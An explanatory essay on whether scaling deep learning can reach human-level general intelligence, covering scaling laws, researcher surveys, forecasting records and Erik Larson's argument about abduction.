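# Can scaling up deep learning reach human-level general intelligence?

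## What the question asks and how researchers are divided

Deep learning creates computer programs by making repeated small corrections to a large network of numbers so that it better fits a set of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built this way. For more than a decade, deep learning systems have improved largely because developers made them bigger and gave them more data, computation and training. Researchers call this scaling. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will lead to AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that predictions of early AGI help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing hardware and the energy to run it.

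### How a network computes and learns

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. To handle text, software first cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through many layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Without the non-linear step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Language models also use a step called attention, in which the network computes from the text how heavily each token should draw on the others. Attention, too, comes down to multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear function.

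The chips do all this in floating-point arithmetic, a binary form of scientific notation in which every number has a fixed number of digits and an exponent. Most results therefore carry a small rounding error. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, or parameters, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Transformer's overview of the researchers who doubt scaling.

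A single unit can show how learning works. Suppose its inputs are 2 and 1, and its weights are 0.5 and −0.3. Its output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.7. If the correct output is 1, the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The slope of that error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (0.7 − 1) × 2 = −1.2, which is negative, so raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, training raises the weight by 0.05 × 1.2, from 0.5 to 0.56. The same calculation for the second weight gives a slope of −0.6 and moves it from −0.3 to −0.27. With the new weights, the same inputs produce 0.85, and the squared error falls to 0.0225. Training a real model means adjusting every weight at once in this way, repeatedly, across trillions of tokens.

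In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of its data. It gives a probability to every possible token, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate this error to the model's size, data and computation. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and training makes the outputs that scored well more likely.

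After that, the developers freeze the weights. A finished model can still do better on a hard question if it gets more inference compute, the computation it uses to answer, for example by writing pages of reasoning first. It can also work inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Neither changes the weights, so the model does not learn anything lasting from its work.

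### Three kinds of inference

Much of the argument about these systems concerns what kind of reasoning a procedure like this can produce. Philosophers distinguish deduction, induction and abduction, and the example of a wet kitchen floor can illustrate all three.

A woman who has found water on the floor after each of her last ten dishwasher runs expects it after the next one. She is using induction, which generalises from observed cases to unobserved ones. One morning the floor is wet although nobody ran the dishwasher. The night was very cold, and she thinks a pipe may have frozen and split. This is abduction, inferring an explanation for a surprising fact, and her record of past puddles did not contain that explanation. She then reasons that if a pipe on her side of the meter is leaking, the meter must be turning even with every tap shut, so she goes to look at it. That reasoning is deduction,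 which draws what must follow from given premises.

Of deduction, induction and abduction, only deduction guarantees its conclusion, and only if the premises are true. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considered the interplay of all three the basis of the scientific method, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence notes in a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Correcting weights to fit past examples looks much like induction, and the computer scientist Erik Larson argues from this that deep learning lacks deduction and abduction. The resemblance alone does not settle whether a network that learns inductively can come to reason in other ways.

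### What would count as AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND Corporation, lists eight definitions of the term. OpenAI's charter describes systems that perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another definition, common in expert surveys, requires a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a third, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. By that measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the weakest areas.

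A system that can do any office job well but has no body may well count as general intelligence under the Hendrycks definition, provided its memory is good enough. If the test is whether it can do most human professions, it probably fails without a capable robot, because it would have to cook, nurse and rewire houses. Under OpenAI's charter, the answer depends on what "most" means and whose work counts.

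Public claims about progress toward AGI shift in the same way. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes a 2026 estimate by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of "70 to 80% there"; by AGI he meant AI that can do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

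Wording alone can move expert estimates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A machine that could outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so some of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

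### Three meanings of "cannot", and what counts as current

People who say that deep learning cannot reach AGI may be making any of these claims:

- **No digital computer could do it.** Something in human thought would have to be beyond any computation. This would rule out every program on every chip, a perfect simulation of a brain included.
- **No system that learns from data could do it.** Programs with hand-written knowledge might still succeed. Anyone who holds this view owes an account of why a child's experience does not count as data.
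- **Current methods will not do it by scale alone.** A new architecture or training method might, possibly soon.

The three claims are nested, with the stronger implying the weaker. If no digital computer can reach AGI, then no learning program running on one can, and scaling up such a program will not help. The weaker claims do not imply the stronger ones, so if scaling stalled, we would learn almost nothing about the limits of computers in general. A scaled-up network that did reach AGI would refute all three claims.

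The mildest claim is also the vaguest, because its meaning depends on what "current" covers. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune reported. His claim is about large language models, and the alternative he proposes is another kind of deep network. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a broader objection. He told Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass one way from input to output, and that such circuits are a poor way to represent concepts.

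Language models with reinforcement learning, tools and a harness fall in between, and this is how people now use the strongest systems. *Position* (2026) argues for "agentic" systems over scaling one monolithic model, which it says brings diminishing returns. Sarma and colleagues, however, describe the pro-scaling view as already including tool use, document retrieval, written-out reasoning and incremental improvements to the architecture. So if a language model with tools reached AGI, one side could credit scaling, while the other could call it proof that scaling one model was not enough.

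It is more useful to define scaling broadly, as adding computation, data, parameters, trial-and-error training or time to work through each answer, without a new basic method. Nobody now proposes scaling a bare next-token predictor, so showing that one falls short would do little to settle whether scaling can reach human-level general intelligence.

### How opinion divides

Sceptics most often cite a survey result from the AAAI report of March 2025, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) cite it in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Live Science reported it as a verdict on large language models, but the wording was broader and left respondents to decide what "current" covered. The association surveyed its community while a panel of 24 researchers wrote the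 report's chapters, and 475 people responded. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research; roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

The 76% figure should be treated with some caution. It may well rest on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer; slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI. Respondents were also markedly sympathetic to symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. This may be a considered view based on a good knowledge of the alternatives, or it may reflect their training.

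The survey is also out of date. Live Science reported, as one reason for doubt, that benchmark scores had levelled off and OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI had reached GPT-5.2 by December 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, Sarma and colleagues record a rise from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 model to 35% for GPT-5.2 and 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The plateau is therefore no longer an argument against scaling, though these results don't prove that scaling will suffice.

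Researchers who doubt scaling don't necessarily doubt AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed 4,260 people who had written AI papers in June and July 2024, before the AAAI report came out. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The survey didn't define AGI, and only about 5% of the people invited completed it. Still, the two results are consistent, as many researchers seem to expect AGI eventually and to think that it needs new ideas.

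A small, more recent poll points in the same direction. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to the Romanian outlet Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained on.

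| View in the October 2026 poll | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI is impossible | 3.9% |

The first three rows show answers to one question, and the last two show answers to another. More people said that AGI exists than said that current methods are enough to build it, which is odd because any AGI that exists was built with current methods. At least three respondents must have said that AGI exists without saying that current methods are enough. The drop from 76% to 52.4% doesn't measure a change of mind, because the questions and the samples both differ. The poll does suggest that few researchers think AGI is impossible, and that the current dispute is over whether a breakthrough is still needed.

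Company leaders tend to be more confident. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Sarma and colleagues point out a circularity, since the firms that invest the most are often those that announce the earliest dates. But opinion does not divide neatly between companies and universities. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was among the first to show what scale could do, now says this is an age of research again, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer).

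Sarma and colleagues sort the technical dispute into two camps. (Language models drafted most of their text and RAND's researchers checked it, so it is best read as a summary of other people's positions.) "Scaling maximalists" expect larger versions of today's systems, with help from AI that assists AI research, to lead to AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think today's systems are missing something. Those who think a few targeted innovations will be enough expect AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, while those who see fundamental limits in deep learning expect it in the 2050s or later. There are also economic sceptics, who mostly question how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed.

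The camps disagree about whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains will add up to general intelligence. It is possible to expect further gains without expecting general intelligence. Some sceptics go further and hold that today's systems cannot even invent the architecture that would succeed them, in which case people would have to invent it. Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores alone will not persuade either camp. Sarma and colleagues would instead look at training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and at whether the resulting models stay reliable on long, multi-step problems and on tasks unlike any in their training.

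## The case that scaling will be enough

People who expect scaling to be enough usually argue in four steps. First, a network's prediction error falls in a regular way as the network grows and trains on more data. Second, as that error has fallen, networks have become able to do more kinds of tasks. Third, the human brain is itself a large network that learns, so a large network that learns can be general. Fourth, the trend has continued past every point where people expected it to stop.

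The pseudonymous essayist Gwern combined most of these arguments in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 and worked in much the same way, yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. In the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers who have a network design that scales can simply keep enlarging it, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on so much varied data. Gwern attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he said expected to need scale but also planned to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

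### How error falls with scale

DeepMind also produced the best-known scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final errors:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants estimated by the fit. A/N^α is the extra error from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra error from having finite data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E does not shrink, because it represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which remains even for an ideal predictor. For example, no predictor, however intelligent, can reliably guess the name that follows "my sister's name is".

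DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team's results implied that a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, would make better use of the same computation. The team built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule minimises error only for a fixed training budget. Developers now train many small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

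The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points by reading colours off a chart in the original paper, then fitted the formula again. Margins of error as narrow as the original ones would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original team's lead authors later confirmed the cause. The team had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early.

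| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The old constants implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, which was odd because the team had trained Chinchilla at 20. The new constants imply about 20.

Chinchilla makes a convenient worked example. With N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion and the corrected constants, the formula gives

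L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974.

Now multiply both the parameters and the data by ten:

L = 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.886.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second model needs roughly 6 × 10^25, a hundred times as many as the first. The error falls by 0.088, or 4.4%, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%. E caps it at 16.2%.

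The hundredfold increase lowers the total error only slightly because most of that error is E, which nobody can remove. The part above E falls from 0.157 to 0.069, a cut of 56%, although another cut of that size would take another hundredfold increase. The old constants put Chinchilla 0.227 above E, so refitting the curve shrank the estimate of what was left to learn by nearly a third. The standard error on E is still 0.03, so nobody knows exactly how much is left.

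### Why better prediction might require understanding

Whether 0.088 is a lot depends on what a model has to learn to get it. Gwern answers this by following a model through training and measuring its error in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the error to around 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, though the output is still gibberish. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences start to make sense.

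After that the gains become tiny. A model that always matches pronouns to names scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses between "he" and "she", yet any reader would notice the difference. People score about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that the remaining gap between models and people contains nearly everything we would call thought, such as working out whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak, or who at a dinner party is plotting against whom. So a very small fall in average error can mean a large gain in ability.

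Chess is a simpler example. Suppose a model has to predict the next move in the written record of a game between two strong players. Counting common moves will help in the opening. Later, the game reaches positions that nobody has reached before, and the model can improve only by keeping track of the pieces and what a strong player would want to do with them, because those are what produced the record.

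Gwern suggests that memorising is the easy option for a network only while its data is limited. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would take to encode a general method of addition. With an internet's worth of sums, a table of answers would take up too much space, so training favours the method. This mechanism is plausible, but researchers still debate why networks don't just memorise their data.

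Language models learn to represent what words mean, an ability that early researchers had expected to build by hand. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright notes that these models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and end it with a detailed system for representing meaning. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, saying in 2018 that a system with no built-in linguistic knowledge "works much better".

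The argument shows that a near-perfect predictor of human writing would need a model of the things people write about, but not that training can produce such a predictor. Gwern lists ways it could fail: there might not be enough text in the world, networks might keep learning facts but never learn to reason, or abstraction might require another architecture. For years he found the thesis "logically impeccable" but unconvincing, until GPT-3 changed his mind. He knew of no one who had predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear where they did.

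### The brain and the Bitter Lesson

Gwern also points out that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains. The blogger Scott Alexander developed this point in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the roughly five million years separating people from chimpanzees gave evolution time to enlarge the brain, but probably not to invent a fundamentally new design. Brains are also flexible. When one region dies, another can often take over its work, and readers have a fairly consistent brain area for reading even though writing is too recent for evolution to have produced one. By an estimate he called "irresponsible", the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as GPT-3.

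Alexander was close to 50-50 on this, which seems about right for the evidence. The brain proves that a physical network can learn to be generally intelligent, but not that one can do so by predicting text. Alexander also accepts that evolution hard-coded much of the brain's structure.

The history of the field offers a different kind of support. In the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods which make use of computation have won in the end, "and by a large margin", over methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models outperformed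 systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed features such as edges and "generalized cylinders".

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if the computation available to them were fixed. Building in their own knowledge helps over the length of a project and is satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and the hand-built parts make it harder to use methods that can take advantage of more of it.

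This is good evidence against betting on hand-written rules of reasoning, but weaker evidence for language models. Sutton says that search and learning are the two methods that scale without limit, and he wants machines that can discover things for themselves, "not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained on the internet contains a great deal of what we have discovered, and Sutton has since become a critic of language models. The lesson also leaves room for better general methods. For example, more of the search used in chess programs was not enough for Go, which also required learning.

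### Scaling beyond pretraining

By the end of 2024, progress from adding more parameters and more text seemed to be slowing. In an essay that Willison (2024) summarised, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl noted that no large laboratory had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. Attention had moved to inference compute, the computation a model uses after training. Willison (2024) also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But Clark thought it wrong to say that scaling had reached its limit, because developers could now scale inference compute as well.

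Suppose a model solves a type of problem on one attempt in ten. If it makes 20 independent attempts and can check each answer, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Reinforcement learning can then raise its success rate on the first try. It also makes long written reasoning more useful, because the model learns which ways of working lead to right answers. This all requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, which is easy in arithmetic and hard in, say, biography.

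According to the writer Benjamin Todd, developers are now simultaneously scaling pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the software that turns a model into an agent. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, 2.5 times as much investment in hardware, and algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes two years.

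### Where the argument is weak

A scaling law predicts error, but nobody has a formula that converts error into ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, raised this objection in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that scaling had improved the prediction of words in a sentence, which is not the same as comprehension. Later that year, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he cited BIG-bench, a study with 442 authors that found progress with scale on some measures but not on others.

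Supporters can reply that models have in practice become more capable as their error has fallen. Chinchilla's team, for example, chose its size to reduce error, and the model then did better on exams. Alexander added that each GPT model had solved more reasoning problems than the one before, and that Marcus couldn't name a kind of problem that no future version would solve. This is decent evidence that lower error goes with greater ability, but it doesn't show what a model with an error of 1.886 will be able to do, let alone what error would amount to general intelligence.

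Marcus also called scaling laws observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips. The laws have needed revision. The first widely used one, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. The standard fitting procedure also involves some guesswork, since it tries starting values from a range that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes as entirely heuristic. The enlarged model in the worked example also has over forty times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula.

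The best reply to this is that scaling trends have held so far. GPT-3 landed on the curve that Kaplan's team had drawn from far smaller models, and in 2026 Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would soon stop working. Genewein and colleagues take a middle position, calling scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but acknowledging cases in which simple ones break down. That supports confidence about the next model or two, but the curve alone is weaker evidence the further ahead one looks.

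Supporters also risk defining scaling so broadly that any method that works counts. The claim that scaling will be enough would then be true by definition and uninformative. In 2020 scaling meant bigger networks and more text. Since then its supporters have added reinforcement learning, written-out reasoning and agent software, each of which required some invention. Better algorithms also account for a third of "effective compute".

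In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that the definition matters less than people think. New methods have tended to arrive when an old one stopped improving with more computation, and they let scaling continue. Laboratories have little reason to risk trying new methods before then. He also roughly estimates a 25% chance of an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, within three years. This assumes that the wait is likely to be about as long as the nine years since the transformer appeared. Patel (2023) had drawn the opposite conclusion in *Will scaling work?*, that without scaling the path to AGI looked much longer.

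In his reply, Alexander defends an early date for AGI by giving up the claim that scaling alone will produce it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has similarly said he would bet on another architecture "as big of a gain" as transformers were, according to Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. The title slightly overstates the quotation, since an invention can be a huge gain without being necessary.

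The broad definition of scaling excludes new basic methods, so the thesis can still fail under it. Scaling will not have been enough if AGI turns out to depend on such a method, or on the design Marcus proposed in 2022, in which a language model is one component alongside a memory of explicit symbolic statements.

### The forecasting record

Marcus wrote in his March 2022 "wall" essay that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns, and that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. GPT-3 was given the start of a story in which a thirsty person had poured a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. A symbol-based program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one in a contest at the dungeon game NetHack.

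The essay was a poor forecast of the next few years. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't reach AGI, which is still an open question. A comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently his, makes the narrower claim that training on more data alone would not fix reasoning or invented facts. That claim has held up better. Much of the later improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and inference compute, so whether it counts against Marcus again depends on whether those count as scaling.

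In June 2022, Marcus and Alexander put numbers on their dispute. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He gave a 90% chance that AGI would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. But he gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without a further paradigm shift, so the best-known defender of scaling in this argument thought a shift more likely than not. Marcus put the chance that a shift was needed at 90%, and the chance that it would involve symbols at 80%. He also promised to post a video admitting his error if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

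The same month, Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would get at least three of five awkward prompts right. One was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. He claimed victory after three months, but independent raters accepted only one of the five. In January 2024 they gave a newer model two out of five. ChatGPT 4o got all five in June 2025, as he reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

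Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that the result showed any general mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, and the same model failed when he asked for a five-legged dog beside a three-headed bear. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

In October 2026, Todd (2026) published the widest scoring of forecasts so far, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. It covers 18 months of predictions, including his own.

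| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
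| Solving an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, but had not expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

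Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. He set his forecasts partway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster one continued. He also didn't appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The mathematics results count against the sceptics. Todd himself had expected a gap between answering problems with known solutions, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". However, mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can often check the answer. These forecasts were also about what AI would do, not how, so their failure counts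 against people who expected a stall more than against people who expected new methods.

Enthusiasts have been worse at predicting the effects of better AI. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, says they were right that AI would improve very fast, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Hinton famously told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists still have plenty of work. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton said that cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans. He had also misjudged the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who didn't much like people and spent his working life interpreting scans.

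## The case that learning from statistics replaces other kinds of reasoning

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Erik Larson, who works on language processing, argues that bigger networks only get better at induction, while general intelligence depends on abduction. If he is right, prediction error could keep falling for decades without bringing AGI any closer.

His argument has four steps:

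1. Understanding language and everyday situations requires abduction.
2. Machine learning is induction.
3. Induction cannot produce abduction, either alone or combined with deduction.
4. So more data and faster computers will not give a machine human-level understanding.

Larson calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown", according to *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, The New Atlantis' review of his book. He does not say it is impossible, but he thinks the field needs a fundamental breakthrough first. His conclusion is stronger than the claim that deep learning needs a new architecture, because it rules out every method that works purely by generalising from data.

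### What Peirce meant by abduction

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Peirce's view that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. In his scheme, someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would not be surprising, so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

If A implies C, and C is true, we can only suspect that A is true, because something else may have caused C. Presenting this inference as a deduction is a fallacy. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that the inference is still useful because it suggests a good candidate to investigate.

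TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, which combines a review of Larson's book with an interview, uses a wet street to illustrate induction, deduction and abduction. A woman steps outside on a sunny morning and finds the road wet. Wet roads have nearly always meant rain in the past, so she infers by induction that it has rained. But rain would have wet the pavement too, and the pavement is dry, so she deduces that it did not rain. Then she sees a street-washing tanker parked nearby. If the tanker had just washed the road, that would explain why the road is wet and the pavement is dry, so she infers by abduction that it probably did.

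If she had relied only on past frequency, she would have settled on rain. Larson asks how she came to consider the tanker out of all the things she could have considered. He writes that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" and somehow guess well.

Larson's argument is about what any competent adult does all day, as well as about genius. Drawing on Peirce, he finds abduction in ordinary conversation, in following a story and even in recognising an azalea. His grander examples include Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre when plenty of data supported the Earth-centred model, and Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who works out that an orangutan committed a double murder.

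### Earlier attempts to program abduction

Researchers tried to build abduction into computers well before large language models. In abductive logic programming, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, a programmer writes rules and a list of permitted assumptions. The program then searches for assumptions from which an observed fact would follow. Larson told TechTalks that these systems only reformulated logic programming, which is a variant of deduction.

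Bayesian networks were another attempt. They store the probability of each possible cause and the probability that each cause would produce the evidence. Multiplying the two shows how likely the causes are relative to each other. Suppose that one morning the chance of rain is 20% and the chance of a street-washing tanker is 5%, and that rain would leave the road wet and the pavement dry 1% of the time, and a tanker 80% of the time. The products are 0.002 for rain and 0.04 for the tanker, so if the road is wet and the pavement dry, the tanker is 20 times as likely to be the cause, although rain is four times as common.

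Floridi and colleagues accept that a Bayesian network that finds the most likely cause of a patient's symptoms is in effect inferring the best explanation. Larson calls this "abduction in name only" and considers it a variant of induction.

His complaint makes most sense as a point about where hypotheses come from. Selecting a hypothesis from a list is a different task from generating the list. The network in the example selected the tanker, but a person had put the tanker on the list. If the real cause was a burst water main and nobody had listed it, the network would give it zero probability, however much data it had about rain and tankers.

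Larson also argues that combining deduction and induction would not help, because deduction, induction and abduction are "formally distinct" and no two of them can be combined into the third. The three are distinct, and *Abductive functional programming, a semantic approach* (2017) sets them out as different arrangements of the same statements (A, B and the rule "A implies B"). Deduction infers B from A and the rule, induction infers the rule from A and B, and abduction infers A from B and the rule.

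However, this is a fact about premises and conclusions, and it doesn't limit what mechanism can get from one to the other. A brain cell, roughly speaking, adds up incoming signals and fires if the total is high enough. People can do deduction, induction and abduction with brains made of such cells, even though adding up signals is none of these.

### Exceptions

Larson's most concrete objection to induction is that it handles exceptions badly. An inductive system predicts the future from prior cases, he says in Mind Matters' *Did Alan Turing’s Change of Heart Set AI on the Wrong Path?*, so anything new is a major problem for it. His example is a system that has learned that swans are white and then encounters a black one from Australia. He adds that nobody could work out what to say next in a conversation just by having "ingested a million prior conversations".

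That last claim has not held up well. Language models learned to hold conversations from very large amounts of text, some of it conversation. Conversation was Larson's example of something that needs abduction, so either language models can do some abduction or conversation needs less of it than he thought. William Dembski, a mathematician and prominent advocate of intelligent design, had considered Larson's case ironclad, but in *Inferring the Best Explanation via Artificial Intelligence* (2023) he reported that two days with ChatGPT had changed his mind.

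Larson has kept his main position. The publisher's description of his 2026 book with Chee-We Ng still says that most leading models "rely on statistical induction at scale". In *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, Larson (2026) puts more weight on grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it refers to. He expects models to do worse when a physical situation is slightly unusual, such as a container with an odd opening.

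The swan example is weaker than it looks because every learner faces the same problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts David Hume's 1748 argument that repeated observations cannot deductively establish a universal law. Europeans who had seen only white swans were also wrong to conclude that all swans were white, since Australia had black ones. People do have an advantage after seeing their first black swan, because they can remember it for life, while a model with frozen weights can take account of it only while it is in the model's input.

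### How a system learns and how it then reasons

Larson's second premise has plenty of support. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls machine learning "in essence, automated induction". But *Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data* (2022) argues that machine learning is abduction, because a learner starts with observations and no hypothesis, and has to find the pattern that unites them. *Abductive functional programming* similarly treats a model's parameters as the explanation of its data, and training as the search for the best explanation.

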